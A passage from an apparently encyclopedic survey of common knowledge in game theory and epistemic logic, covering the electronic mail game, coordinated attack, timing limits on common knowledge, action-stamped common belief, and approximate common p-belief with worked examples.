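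Real people also decide whether to send messages, and sending and reading them takes some effort. Binmore and Samuelson's *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game* (2001) adds both features to the game and finds several equilibria. In one, the players ignore messages altogether, and in another, Rowena sends a single message and both choose B if it arrives. De Jaegher finds that a close relative of this game also has equilibria with long chains of confirmations. If Rowena expects Colin to go to the cinema only after six messages, she has no reason to go after two. The players coordinate in such an equilibrium when every message arrives, but, like the pilots, they coordinate less often as the chain gets longer.

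De Jaegher argues that such chains wouldn't last if players could say "OK" without having heard anything. To discourage a false "OK", the player who detects it would have to stay at home but still reply as if nothing were wrong, because a missing reply would warn the other player, who would then stay at home too and avoid most of the punishment. But nobody gains from paying to send a reply and then staying at home. An unexpected "OK" is also probably an attempt to rescue the plan, since someone who didn't intend to go to the cinema would have no reason to pay for a message. With these considerations included, the only equilibria of this kind that survive are those with one message or with one message and a reply.

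With the numbers above, and ignoring the small cost of communicating, Rowena's expected payoff in game b is 0.7 with the single message and 0.81 with the message and a reply, while Colin's is 0.9 with the single message and 0.63 with the reply. Each does better when the other risks going alone.

Stephen Morris, however, argues in *Faulty Communication* that the original result still holds when messages are timed more realistically. It also holds with more than two players, if they meet publicly but never all together, and it may hold when people choose whether to communicate. Morris and Shin add that people often can't design their own information. Two investors who each get a slightly inaccurate report about the same company face much the same difficulty as Rowena and Colin, though they have never exchanged a message.

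### Is common knowledge of rationality to blame?

Lederman thinks that even with the original messages, it can make sense to attack or to choose B. For the generals, he sets out three claims that can't all be true:

- Rational generals attack only if they have common belief that they will both attack. (Common belief is like common knowledge, except that the beliefs may be false.)
- No finite number of messages gives them this common belief.
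- It can be rational to attack after a finite number of messages.

One could give up the third claim and accept that the generals should never attack. Lederman imagines them explaining to their queen that they weren't quite ready because they had exchanged only seventeen messages. By "rational" he means only that an action makes sense, and a theory on which attacking never makes sense would have to call much ordinary behaviour a mistake. People in experiments often act after a few messages, and they face similar uncertainty in daily life.

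One could instead give up the second claim and say that five or six messages are enough for common belief in practice. Lederman grants that this may be true of some people. But a general could notice that he lacks some level of knowledge and still attack, reasoning that his colleague has received three messages and any sensible person would attack after that.

So he rejects the first claim, which rests on more assumptions than it seems to. Suppose that a general attacks only if he believes that the other will, and that if he attacks, he believes that he is attacking. If both attack, each believes that both are attacking. The next level also requires each to believe that the other meets these two conditions, and the level after that requires each to believe that the other believes this. The argument reaches common belief only if the generals have common belief that neither would attack without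 expecting the other to attack.

Lederman describes a situation in which they lack it. In a simplified form, it has six states in a row:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North attacks | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| South attacks | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

North's cells are {1}, {2,3}, {4,5} and {6}, and South's are {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}. In states 4 and 5, North attacks without knowing whether South will, so he is a fanatic. In the other states, each general who attacks knows that the other is attacking. At state 1, the nearest state with a fanatic is three steps away, so the generals have level-2 knowledge that neither of them is one. The nearest state in which South does not attack is four steps away, so they have level-3 knowledge that both are attacking. Neither fact is common knowledge, yet both generals sensibly attack. Adding more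 states to the middle of the row gives the same result for any finite number of levels.

One objection is that the puzzle comes back if the story stipulates that the generals have common belief in each other's rationality. Lederman agrees that they could not attack in that case, but he sees nothing paradoxical about it. Attacking seemed sensible because the generals were ordinary people, and ordinary people may well lack this common belief.

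His version of the mail game works in much the same way, with p = 0.1 and the same payoffs in game b. Suppose Colin sees 1 and thinks there is a 60% chance that Rowena is reckless and chooses B after sending only one message, and a 40% chance that she waits until she has sent two. His expected payoff from B is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (9/19 − 20/19) = 7/19, which is more than 0, so he chooses B. A sensible Rowena who thinks Colin is 60% likely to behave this way can then choose B when she sees 2.

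The suspicion has to be fairly strong. By the same calculation, Colin should choose A if he thinks the chance that Rowena is reckless is below 11/30, or about 37%. If he lost 10 instead of 2 by choosing B alone, that threshold would rise to about 83%. Lederman's example shows that sensible players can coordinate without common knowledge that they optimise, but a slight doubt about the other player wouldn't be enough here, and generals who fear a disastrous defeat would need a very strong suspicion.

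Lederman accepts that giving up some other common knowledge assumptions, instead of common knowledge of rationality, would also resolve the two puzzles. He mainly objects to the view that the puzzles prove that people need common knowledge to coordinate. A 1995 textbook by Fagin and colleagues, for example, calls it "a prerequisite for day-to-day activities of coordination and agreement". Lederman compares this view to an engineer concluding that bridges have no length because physicists often find it convenient to treat objects as points. Morris (2002), in *Coordination, Communication, and Common Knowledge*, views the models more favorably, arguing that they help to explain how people coordinate under uncertainty and what communication does for them.

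### Attacking at random

Another way around the impossibility proof, used by computer scientists, is to let the plan involve chance. In *randomised coordinated attack*, several computers, called processes, each start with a 0 or a 1 and exchange messages for R rounds. An adversary decides which messages go missing. If any process starts with 0, all must decide 0 ("don't attack"). If all start with 1 and every message arrives, all must decide 1. In all other cases they may disagree, but only with small probability.

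A fixed rule such as "attack after three confirmations" fails against an adversary who knows it, because the adversary can let one process reach three and stop the other at two. George Varghese and Nancy Lynch solved this problem in 1996 by keeping the number secret. One process picks a number at random from 1 to R and includes it in its messages, which the adversary can't read. Each process also tracks its *information level*, which starts at 0 and rises to 1 when the process has heard, directly or indirectly, from all the others. After that, its level is always one more than the lowest level it knows the others have reached. At the end, a process decides 1 if it knows the secret number, knows that every process started with 1, and has a level at least as high as the secret number.

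The final levels of any two processes differ by at most one, so the processes can disagree only if the secret number equals the higher level. This has probability 1/R, where R is the number of rounds, so with ten rounds the chance of disagreement is at most 10%.

Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) prove in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* that a process's information level is the depth of its nested knowledge. A process at level 1 knows what every process started with. At level 2, it knows that everyone knows this, and at level 3, it knows that everyone knows that everyone knows it. In general, a process at level n knows that the starting values are level-(n − 1) knowledge, but not that they are level-n knowledge. So under Varghese and Lynch's plan, a process attacks if its nested knowledge reaches a randomly chosen depth.

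Varghese and Lynch had shown that no plan could bring the chance of disagreement below 1/(R + 1). Lehnherr and Rajsbaum raise this bound to 1/R, so the 1996 plan is the best possible. They consider two processes that both start with 1. If no messages arrive, neither can rule out that the other started with 0, so each attacks with probability 0. If every message arrives, each must attack with probability 1. A chain of cases connects these two extremes. For each pair of neighboring cases, one of the processes can't tell the two apart, so it attacks with the same probability in both. In any one case, the two processes' probabilities can differ by at most the permitted chance of disagreement. The probability must therefore rise from 0 to 1 in R steps, each no larger than the permitted chance of disagreement, so that chance must be at least 1/R.

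If the permitted chance of disagreement is 0, the probability can't rise at all, which is the generals' original problem. Otherwise, each extra round helps a little, and a hundred rounds reduce the chance of disagreement to 1%. The processes benefit from each extra level because they follow their program whatever the risk to themselves, while Rowena and Colin each decide whether to take the risk.

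## Can common knowledge be reached in practice?

The computer scientists Halpern and Moses proved in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990) that practical systems can't attain common knowledge, even when every message arrives. Slight uncertainty about when messages arrive is enough to prevent it.

People can only acquire common knowledge at the same time. If a fact is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is, so there is never a moment when one person knows this and another doesn't. If people can't be sure of learning something at the same instant, it won't become common knowledge.

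### A message that takes one or two seconds

Suppose Alice sends Bob a message that takes either one or two seconds to arrive, and Bob doesn't know when she sent it. After two seconds, Alice knows that he has it. But if it has only just arrived, he can't rule out that she sent it one second ago and is still unsure whether he has it. After three seconds, she knows that he knows that she knows he has it. Each further second adds one more "he knows that she knows", so after an hour they have well over 3,000 of these, but it still isn't common knowledge that the message arrived.

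Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, give a short proof that they never will. It compares two *histories*, meaning two complete courses of events:

| | Message takes | Alice's watch | Bob's watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First history | 1 second | accurate | accurate |
| Second history | 2 seconds | accurate | 1 second slow |

Alice can't tell the two histories apart. Bob can't either, because the message arrives at the same time on his watch in both. But in the second history, everything happens to him one second later. Suppose that in the first history the message first became common knowledge ten seconds after Alice sent it. She would know this at ten seconds. Since she can't rule out the second history, the message must be common knowledge at ten seconds there too. But at ten seconds in the second history, Bob has only the information he had at nine seconds in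 the first, when the message was not yet common knowledge. So it can't be common knowledge at ten seconds in the second history, which is a contradiction.

The argument works just as well if the uncertainty is a nanosecond, because it depends on whether Alice and Bob can make the change at the same time. Fagin and colleagues point out that if the two share a clock and Alice writes the time of sending in the message, the message becomes common knowledge two seconds after that time, because both know that it must have arrived by then. They also show that the difficulty doesn't come from the infinite number of levels. In a finite system, some finite level of knowledge amounts to common knowledge, and that level can't be reached either.

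### Conversations without a shared clock

When Geanakoplos proved that people who keep watching one another's actions will end up with common knowledge of them, he assumed that everybody always knows what time it is. Gonczarowski and Moses drop this assumption for two people. In their version, each person's clock starts at a moment the other doesn't know, and messages in each direction take an unknown but constant time. They prove that if a fact isn't common knowledge at the start, it never becomes common knowledge, however many messages the two exchange and whatever the messages contain. (The one exception is when messages in both directions take the shortest possible time, since then a round trip can reveal both delays.)

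The proof again uses a second, imagined history. In it, Alice's clock starts one second later, messages to her take one second longer, and messages to Bob take one second less. Alice then has the same experiences as in the real history, but one second later, while Bob has the same experiences at the same times. If the fact is not common knowledge at some moment in the real history, it is not common knowledge one second later in the imagined history, because Alice can't distinguish the two moments. Bob can't distinguish that later moment from the same moment in the real history, so the fact isn't common knowledge then in the real history either. The same argument applies to each following second, and so on for ever.

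Taken literally, this means that nothing people say on a video call becomes common knowledge, because the connection's delay always varies a little. Even two people who shake hands on a deal while looking each other in the eye don't have common knowledge of it, because their brains take slightly different and uncertain times to process what they see.

Fagin and colleagues ask when a model can ignore delays of a few milliseconds. In a simple model of the muddy children puzzle, the father speaks in one round, the children answer in the next, and his remark becomes common knowledge. In a finer model, each child needs between 8 and 10 milliseconds to take in what anyone says, and the remark doesn't become common knowledge. But in both models, a child who sees k muddy foreheads can correctly say "no" to the first k questions and "yes" after that, provided that the father waits for everyone before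 asking again. The simple model is therefore good enough for the puzzle, though it wouldn't be if the children had to answer at exactly the same instant. So whether people have common knowledge can depend on how finely the modeller divides time, and whether this matters depends on what the people are trying to do.

### Acting at nearly the same time

People seldom need to act at exactly the same instant, and Halpern and Moses defined weaker forms of common knowledge for looser kinds of coordination.

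| Form | When each person knows the fact | What it lets the group do |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | At the same instant | Act at exactly the same instant |
| ε-common knowledge | Within a period of length ε | Act no more than ε apart |
| Eventual common knowledge | At some time or other | Ensure that if one person acts, everyone acts sooner or later |
| Timestamped common knowledge | When her own clock reads T | Each act when her own clock reads T |

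The higher levels of knowledge follow the same timing as the first. In ε-common knowledge, for instance, within some period of length ε everyone comes to know both the fact and that it is ε-common knowledge.

If messengers always arrive within an hour, one general can send the message "attack" and attack at once, and the other can attack on receiving it, so they never attack more than an hour apart. If messengers always arrive but may take any length of time, the generals can still ensure that neither attacks without the other attacking eventually. This may not help in a battle, but it is enough for two offices that must end up with the same records. But if the enemy can capture messengers, the generals can't even arrange to attack within an hour of each other.

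Timestamped common knowledge applies when people agree to start at nine by their own watches. If they have common knowledge that their watches show the same time, timestamped common knowledge reduces to ordinary common knowledge.

Eventual common knowledge is stronger than the endless sentence "everyone will at some time know that everyone will at some time know ...", because someone could come to know each level at some time without ever knowing them all at once. Fagin and colleagues therefore define it by the circular method, as a state that everyone will at some time know the group to be in.

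### Common knowledge between two events

Gonczarowski and Moses think the problem lies in the definition of common knowledge. They see no clear reason why people a few seconds into a video call should hesitate to act as though the first words were common knowledge. Their definition keeps the infinite levels of knowledge but doesn't require them all to hold at the same moment.

Their definition gives each person an event that she always recognises when it occurs, such as sending or receiving a certain message. Alice "as she sends the message" knows a fact if she does send it at some time in the history, and knows the fact whenever she does. The fact is common knowledge between Alice as she sends the message and Bob as he receives it if:

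- Alice knows it as she sends the message, and Bob knows it as he receives the message;
- each of them, at that same event, knows that the first condition holds;
- each of them, at that same event, knows that the second condition holds, and so on without end.

When nobody's knowledge changes over time, this is the same as the usual definition.

They illustrate how far apart the two events can be with a note sent by carrier pigeon, which takes seven to eight hours to arrive. If pigeons always arrive safely, the sender knows at the release that the recipient will know at the arrival that the sender knew the contents at the release, and so on. The contents are therefore common knowledge between the sender at the release and the recipient at the arrival, even though the recipient doesn't know about the note until it arrives. This holds even if the sender has died by then. In *Back to the Future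 Part II*, Marty McFly receives a letter that Doc Brown left with Western Union 70 years earlier, and its contents are common knowledge between them in this sense.

Geanakoplos's theorem lets us check for common knowledge by finding a public event, without working through the levels. The new definition has a similar shortcut, which Gonczarowski and Moses call the induction rule. Suppose that in every history where a fact is true, each person's event occurs and that person knows the fact when it does. Then in every such history, the fact is common knowledge between them at those events. For the pigeon, the fact is "the sender releases the bird with this note". In every history where this is true, the sender knows it at the release, the bird arrives, and the recipient then knows it too. The fact is therefore common knowledge between the sender at the release and the recipient at the arrival.

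They also prove that sending a message makes its contents common knowledge in this sense exactly when sending and receiving it *co-occur*, meaning that in every history either both happen or neither does. The new definition therefore doesn't require people to learn things at the same instant, and a pigeon could take any length of time, but people must still be certain that the message will arrive. If one bird in a million went astray, the recipient of a note would still know what it said, but the sender couldn't have known when releasing the bird that the recipient would ever read it, and the chain would break at the second level. Real networks sometimes lose messages, so most emails would fail this test too.

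### Agreeing and attacking at different times

Gonczarowski and Moses show that this definition is still strong ento imply Aumann's agreement theorem. Suppose Alice and Bob have a common prior, and it is common knowledge between Alice at her event and Bob at his that her probability for some fact is a and his is b. Then a and b must be equal. The proof applies Aumann's averaging over cells to the set of histories in which the two probabilities are common knowledge in this sense.

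The fact's truth must not change over time. If Alice writes on a rainy Monday and Bob reads the message on a sunny Tuesday, it can be common knowledge between them that she gives "it is raining today" a probability of 1 and he gives it 0. "It is raining in New York at noon on Monday" avoids this problem because its truth doesn't depend on when Bob reads it.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's result about conversations that end in agreement also holds again under this definition. Suppose that every message gives the time on the sender's clock and quotes the time from the message it answers, as an email reply does. After one round trip, the two people have common knowledge, in the new sense, of how long a round trip takes. If there were only finitely many possible situations to begin with, then after a finite time the contents of all their later messages are common knowledge too. Those contents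 include their probabilities, which must therefore be equal. Milgrom and Stokey's argument against speculative trade also extends to traders who agree to a deal online by clicking a button at different times.

Gonczarowski and Moses also use the definition to find equilibria. In their simplest example, two generals want to attack at sundown, and each must begin preparing at least an hour before. Around noon, the first general learns whether conditions are good and sends an emissary to tell the second. The emissary always arrives, but takes between one and two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock, though both can recognise sundown. Good conditions become common knowledge in the usual sense only at sundown, when it is too late to prepare. In the new sense, they are common knowledge between the first general when she sends the emissary and the second when he receives the message, and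 it is an equilibrium for them to begin preparing at those respective times.

They acknowledge that nobody needs a theory of knowledge to find that plan. The theory is more useful when the best plan depends on the details of the communication. They consider a family of games with 100 periods, numbered 0 to 99. In these games, an attack succeeds only if conditions are good, the first general commits by period 49, and the second commits by period 99. A failed attack is infinitely bad.

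- If the first general's messages take 50 or 51 periods, she has to commit before the second has heard anything. She can safely do so, because he is certain to hear in time.
- If her message could take anything from 1 to 100 periods but his replies take only two or three, she has to wait for a reply confirming that he heard early enough.

In every game of this family, the generals can follow the same plan. In each message, a general tells the other everything they have learned so far. Each general attacks on reaching their own part of common knowledge, in the new sense, that conditions are good and that both will reach this point soon enough. The plan is an equilibrium and never leads to a failed attack, and no other plan that avoids failed attacks does better in any circumstances. So the generals can attack in equilibrium only if they can reach this kind of common knowledge. But this result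 depends on the infinite penalty. For finite penalties, it needs a version of common knowledge that uses high probability in place of knowledge.

### Beliefs at the time of acting

At about the same time, Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, independently reached a similar idea while studying teamwork. Theorists in that field had long held that people who act jointly need common belief that everyone will do their part. In the paper's counterexample, General Y finds an enemy camp she is too weak to attack. She has to move on, but knows that General Z will arrive at noon the next day. Following her training, she sets traps to delay the enemy's retreat and leaves a soldier to tell him about them. At 11:30, she receives a false report that the enemy has captured General Z. He arrives at noon, hears about the traps and attacks, and the traps stop the enemy from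 escaping.

The two generals defeated the enemy together, but they never had common belief about what they were doing. Before noon, General Z didn't know that there was an enemy, and from 11:30 General Y thought that General Z would never come. But while General Y was setting the traps, she believed that General Z would attack, and while he was attacking, he believed that she had set them. Each also believed that the other would have the right beliefs when it was their turn to act. Friedenberg and Halpern call this *action-stamped common belief*. A group has it about a fact if everyone believes the fact whenever they act for the group, everyone believes that this is so whenever they act for the group, and so on.

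This would be useful to a robot that works with people. In another of their examples, rescuers go into a collapsed building and make the roof safe for a robot to lift, although this makes it more dangerous for them to leave. They expect the robot in two or three hours, but it takes nearly eight. If the robot needs common belief in the plan, it won't start, because the rescuers may have given up by then, and everyone must wait a week for heavier machinery. If it needs only action-stamped common belief, it can start at once, because it only matters what the rescuers believed while they worked on the roof.

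Friedenberg and Halpern prove that a group has action-stamped common belief that everyone will do their part if and only if its members never act without believing that everyone will. A condition on one level of belief yields infinitely many levels because "never" covers every situation in the model, including those that people merely think others may have in mind. In Lederman's example of the two generals, each sensible general attacks in the belief that the other will, but the model also includes a state, a few steps away, in which a fanatic attacks without that belief. The generals therefore lack action-stamped common belief that both will attack, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary people need it to act together.

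According to Gonczarowski and Moses, Rubinstein's mail game has action-stamped common belief but not their own kind of common knowledge. Suppose that Rowena acts when she sends her first message and Colin acts if he receives it. Each is certain when acting that it is game b, so they have action-stamped common belief that it is. If the message is lost, Colin never acts, and the condition requires nothing of him. Gonczarowski and Moses's definition requires both events to occur, which Rowena can't count on. They think a notion that holds in the mail game shouldn't be called common knowledge, because the usual consequences of common knowledge fail there. Rowena is certain that Colin will know the game if he acts, but she doesn't know whether he will act. Friedenberg and Halpern can reply that they are studying what people must believe when they do act together, and that their theorem is about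 the belief that everyone will do their part, which Rowena doesn't have.

### Do people ever have common knowledge?

In a 1981 study of conversation, Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall argued that people acquire common knowledge by being present together. If two friends sit at the same café table, each can see the other and see that the other sees them. Under the traditional definition this is not enough, because one of them may have noticed the other a fraction of a second earlier. Gonczarowski and Moses side with Clark and Marshall, because the two acts of noticing co-occur as long as neither friend can notice the other without being noticed. But this condition can fail, for example when one friend is absorbed in a book and doesn't notice the other sit down.

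Lewis also thought that public events serve as the basis for common knowledge. He answered the objection that nobody can think through infinitely many levels by saying that the levels are a chain of implications, not steps in anyone's actual reasoning. Margaret Gilbert similarly imagined that each person has a "smooth-reasoner counterpart" who perceives the same things but draws every conclusion. Clark later wrote that common belief can't describe people's mental states because it would require an infinitely large mind. Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, finds this objection weak. He points out that he knows there isn't exactly one unicorn, there aren't exactly two, and so on for every number, without overloading his mind.

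But Lederman thinks people lack common knowledge for a different reason, which applies even to perfect reasoners. He imagines two such reasoners, Roman and Columba, on a game show. The hosts show them a toy sailboat with a mast 100 cm tall, then replace it with another boat chosen at random. If the new mast is taller and both players press their buttons, each wins $1,000. A player who presses when the new mast isn't taller, or when the other player doesn't press, loses $100. The new mast is 300 cm tall, and both can plainly see that it is taller.

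People differ slightly in how tall things look to them. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it looks 299 cm tall to Columba. If it did, then for all she knew it would look 298 cm tall to him, and so on. After 200 steps, the height is 100 cm. So they don't have common knowledge that the mast looks taller than 100 cm to either of them, and Lederman argues that they don't have common knowledge that it is taller than 100 cm. The argument works even if each of them knows exactly how tall the mast looks to them, since every step depends only on not knowing exactly how tall it looks to the other. Lederman thinks a variant of the argument shows that people can't have common knowledge of anything.

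According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Immerman (2021) replies to the argument that people often know of gaps in the possible values. If Roman and Columba knew that thieves had taken every boat with a mast between 100 and 300 cm, the chain of reasoning could not start. But this blocks the chain at every level only if each also knows that the other knows about the theft, and so on, and Lederman could ask how they came to have common knowledge of that. *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (2024) takes the middle position that some of the sceptical arguments are sound but fail for certain people, such as the ideally rational ones in theories of collective rationality.

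Nagel (2024), in *Common knowledge and its limits*, does without the infinite levels. In her view, people have common knowledge when signals such as eye contact unite them in a single state of mind whose contents must be true. This fits the everyday idea of something being out in the open between two people, but it helps game theorists less. Their theorems about agreement and betting rely on public events, so they would apply only if the shared state of mind supplied one.

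Roman and Columba have to decide whether to press. Each can see that the mast is taller, so each gains by pressing if the chance that the other will press is above 1 in 11. Since both can see a mast three times as tall as the first one, each can put the chance far higher than that, even though the chain of "for all he knows" eventually comes down to 100 cm.

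## Can common knowledge be replaced by high-probability belief?

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, defined a weaker form of common knowledge based on the kind of confidence that Roman and Columba have in each other. They kept the infinitely many levels but replaced "knows" at each level with "assigns a probability of at least p to", where p is a number such as 0.9.

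Agent i *p-believes* an event E at the state ω if Pr(E | P_i(ω)) ≥ p, where Pr is the prior probability and p is now the threshold. The *p-belief operator* B_i^p turns E into the event that i p-believes it:

B_i^p(E) = {ω : Pr(E | P_i(ω)) ≥ p}

The event that i p-believes something is a union of her cells, because her probabilities are the same throughout each cell. She is therefore always certain whether she p-believes it.

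A p-belief can be false, since someone who is 90% sure is sometimes wrong. A person can also p-believe two events separately without p-believing that both occur. Before seeing how a fair die has landed, she gives a probability of 5/6 to "it isn't a 1" and 5/6 to "it isn't a 2", but only 2/3 to both together. At p = 0.8, she p-believes each event but not that both occur. In contrast, someone who knows each of two events also knows that both occur, and most of the complications below come from this difference.

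### Three versions

*Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris 1999) shows that, for two agents, replacing knowledge with p-belief gives different results depending on which definition of common knowledge one starts from.

Monderer and Samet call an event E *common p-belief* when everyone p-believes E, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes E, and so on without end. As with common knowledge, a single event is enough to establish all the levels. Call an event F *p-evident* if everyone p-believes F whenever it occurs. Then E is common p-belief at ω exactly when some p-evident event F contains ω and everyone p-believes E whenever F occurs. Unlike the public event used for common knowledge, F need not lie inside E, because the agents may be wrong about E.

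If there is such an F, then everyone p-believes E throughout F. Everyone also p-believes F there, so everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes E, and repeating the argument gives every higher level. For the converse, let F be the event that all the levels hold. Each level implies the one below it, because an agent who p-believes that everyone p-believes E must p-believe E herself. The levels are therefore a shrinking sequence of events whose limit is F. When F occurs, each agent gives every level a probability of at least p, so she also gives F at least p. This makes F p-evident.

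*Iterated p-belief* follows the chains of Geanakoplos's definition. Agent i p-believes E, i p-believes that j p-believes E, i p-believes that j p-believes that i p-believes E, and so on, and the same holds for the chains that start with j. A collection of events can replace these levels, though a single event can't. The collection must contain "i p-believes E" and "j p-believes E" and, for every event F in it, "i p-believes F" and "j p-believes F". E is iterated p-belief at ω if every event in some such collection occurs at ω.

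*Weak common p-belief* comes from Geanakoplos's 1994 handbook chapter. It lets agents disregard some of their information. E is weak common p-belief at ω if it is common p-belief there under the agents' actual partitions, or under coarser ones that merge some of their cells. Equivalently, there are two events that contain ω, F_i made up of i's cells and F_j made up of j's cells, for which these four probabilities are all at least p:

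- Pr(F_j | F_i) and Pr(F_i | F_j);
- Pr(E | F_i) and Pr(E | F_j).

Common p-belief requires the probabilities to be this high in every cell that makes up F_i and F_j, while weak common p-belief requires this only on average.

### Six states

Morris separates the notions with an example that has six equally likely states. Agent i's cells are {1,2}, {3}, {4} and {5,6}, and agent j's are {1,3,4} and {2,5,6}. The event E is {1,2,3}, and p is 0.6.

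| Event | States where it occurs |
|---|---|
| i 0.6-believes E | 1, 2, 3 |
| j 0.6-believes E | 1, 3, 4 |
| i 0.6-believes that j 0.6-believes E | 3, 4 |
| j 0.6-believes that i 0.6-believes E | 1, 3, 4 |
| Both 0.6-believe E | 1, 3 |
| Both 0.6-believe that both 0.6-believe E | 3 |
| Both 0.6-believe the event in the row above | none |

Longer chains only produce {3,4} and {1,3,4} again. State 3 is the only state in all of these events, so E is iterated 0.6-belief only at 3. But E is not common 0.6-belief at any state, because the third level holds at no state.

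Iterated and common p-belief differ here because of j's beliefs at state 3, where j's cell is {1,3,4}. Agent j assigns probability 2/3 to "i 0.6-believes E", which is true at 1 and 3, and 2/3 to "i 0.6-believes that j 0.6-believes E", which is true at 3 and 4. But both are true only at 3, to which j assigns 1/3. Common p-belief requires j to be confident that both events hold together, whereas iterated p-belief only requires confidence in each separately.

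With F_i = {1,2,3,4} and F_j = {1,3,4}, the four probabilities are 3/4, 1, 3/4 and 2/3, so E is weak common 0.6-belief at states 1, 3 and 4. At state 4, E is false and i knows it. Weak common p-belief describes what the agents would believe if they set some of their information aside, so an event can be weak common p-belief even where one of them knows it is false.

The highest p at which an event E is common p-belief measures how close E comes to being common knowledge. A direct search for this p would go through every possible event, and the number of events doubles with each extra state. *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (Krafft, Baker and colleagues, 2016) uses p-evident events to avoid this search. Its algorithm starts with the set of all states and finds the lowest probability that any agent, at any state in the set, gives either to E or to the set itself. It removes the states where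 a probability is that low, along with any others that fall to that level as the set shrinks, then repeats the process with the remaining states.

In the example, i assigns E probability 0 at states 4, 5 and 6, so the procedure removes those states first. In the remaining set {1,2,3}, the lowest probability is j's 1/3 at state 2. Without state 2, the lowest is i's 1/2 at state 1. Removing state 1 leaves only state 3, to which j assigns just 1/3, so the procedure removes it last. E is therefore common 1/2-belief at states 1 and 3 and common 1/3-belief at state 2, and these are the highest possible values of p. The number of steps is at most polynomial in the number of states.

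### Why the three notions coincide only at certainty

When p is 1, the three notions are the same. Someone who is certain of every event in a list, even an infinite list, is certain that they all occur, so considering the events separately or together makes no difference. Ignoring information doesn't help either, because if E has probability 1 on a merged cell, it already had probability 1 on each of the original cells. If every state has positive probability, being certain is the same as knowing, and all three notions are equivalent to common knowledge.

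When p is below 1, common p-belief still implies the other two, but neither of them implies common p-belief. If an agent gives each of K events a probability of at least p, the probability of all K together is guaranteed only to be at least 1 − K(1 − p). With p = 0.99, this bound is 0.9 for ten events and 0 for a hundred. A model with n states has 2^n events, so an event that is iterated p-belief must be common p′-belief with p′ = 1 − 2^n(1 − p). In a small model, iterated p-belief with p very close to 1 therefore implies common p′-belief with p′ also close to 1.

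The guarantee disappears if there is no limit on the number of states. For any p below 1 and any r above 1/2 and up to p, Morris constructs a model in which an event is almost always iterated p-belief but is never common r-belief. A model with p = 0.999 and r = 0.501 needs at least 9 states, and by Morris's count his construction has about 5 × 10^13213. Even then, a guarantee holds when r is below 1/2. For instance, if an event is iterated p-belief with a prior probability of 0.99, for some p of at least 0.4, it is common 0.4-belief with a prior probability of at least 0.97. Morris left open whether iterated p-belief guarantees some degree of weak common p-belief.

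Börgers, and separately Fagin and Halpern, studied a stricter variant of common p-belief, in which each level requires agents to p-believe the conjunction of E and the level below. If an event is common p-belief, it is also common (2p − 1)-belief in the stricter sense, so the choice of definition hardly matters when p is close to 1.

### When more information makes things worse

Suppose someone draws a whole number n, starting from 0, with probability δ(1 − δ)^n. If δ is 0.01, the number is 0 with probability 0.01. Let E be the event that the number isn't 0, which has probability 0.99. If the agents learn nothing about the number, each gives E a probability of 0.99 and is certain that the other does too. E is then common 0.99-belief, whatever the number is.

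Next, suppose that each agent learns roughly what the number is. Agent i's cells are {0}, {1,2}, {3,4} and so on, and agent j's are {0,1}, {2,3}, {4,5} and so on. Whenever the number n is above 0, one of the agents can't tell n from n − 1 and gives n − 1 a probability of 1/1.99, or about 0.503.

- At 1, j thinks the number is probably 0, and so doesn't even 0.5-believe E.
- At 2, both agents know E, but i thinks the number is probably 1, where j doesn't 0.5-believe E.
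- At 3, j thinks the number is probably 2, where i doubts that j believes E.

Each level of belief rules out one more number, and every number is eventually ruled out. For any p of 1/2 or more, E is now not common p-belief at any state.

If the number is 1,000, the informed agents have 999 levels of knowledge of E, while the uninformed ones don't know E at all. In the game, an agent who goes gets 1 if E has occurred and the other agent goes too, and −2 otherwise. Yet the uninformed agents can both go and expect 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97 each, while the informed agents have no equilibrium in which either ever goes.

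So a team's planner can't assume that giving each member better information will help the team coordinate. In this example, the planner should either withhold the news about the number or announce it publicly. If a public announcement told the agents only whether the number was 0, they could go exactly when E occurred and expect 0.99 each. The harm came from giving each agent details that the other couldn't see. The agents can't undo that harm by promising to ignore what they learn, since i would lose by going when she sees a 0.

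E is still weak common 0.99-belief after the agents learn their cells, because it would have been common 0.99-belief if they had less information. More generally, extra information never reduces weak common p-belief.

A planner may also not need everybody to hold the belief. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2020), in *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks*, define *common (p, μ)-belief*, which requires at least a fraction μ of the group to p-believe the event, at least a fraction μ to p-believe that this is so, and so on. They illustrate it with a large network in which each person sees whether four neighbours would be willing to join a revolt. The government is equally likely to be popular or unpopular. Each person is willing to join with probability 4/5 if it is unpopular and 1/5 if it is popular.

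Someone who is willing and has at least two willing neighbours gives a probability of at least 4/5 to the government being unpopular. About 78% of people are in this position if the government is unpopular, and only about 4% are if it isn't. So whenever at least half the population is in this position, at least half the population thinks it about 80% likely, or more, that at least half is. People who see no willing neighbours think this very unlikely, so the whole population does not share a comparable belief.

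### How far apart can opinions be?

If two people with a common prior have approximate common knowledge of their probabilities for an event, those probabilities can differ only slightly, so Aumann's theorem still holds approximately. Suppose i's probability for an event X is q_i and j's is q_j, and let D be the event that they have these probabilities. If D is weak common p-belief at some state, q_i and q_j differ by at most 2(1 − p). Monderer and Samet first proved this bound for common p-belief, and Geanakoplos observed that it also holds for the weak version.

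The proof takes F_i and F_j from the definition of weak common p-belief:

- Keep only the cells of F_i where i's probability for X is q_i, and call the result G_i. Do the same for j to get G_j. Averaging over cells, as in Aumann's proof, gives Pr(X | G_i) = q_i and Pr(X | G_j) = q_j.
- At most a fraction 1 − p of F_i lies outside F_j, and at most 1 − p lies outside D. The rest, at least 2p − 1, lies in both G_i and G_j. So the overlap of G_i and G_j makes up at least r = 2p − 1 of G_i and, by the same argument, of G_j.
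- Let t be the probability of X in the overlap. If X never occurred in the rest of G_i, q_i could be as low as rt. If X always occurred there, q_i could be as high as rt + (1 − r). The same limits apply to q_j.

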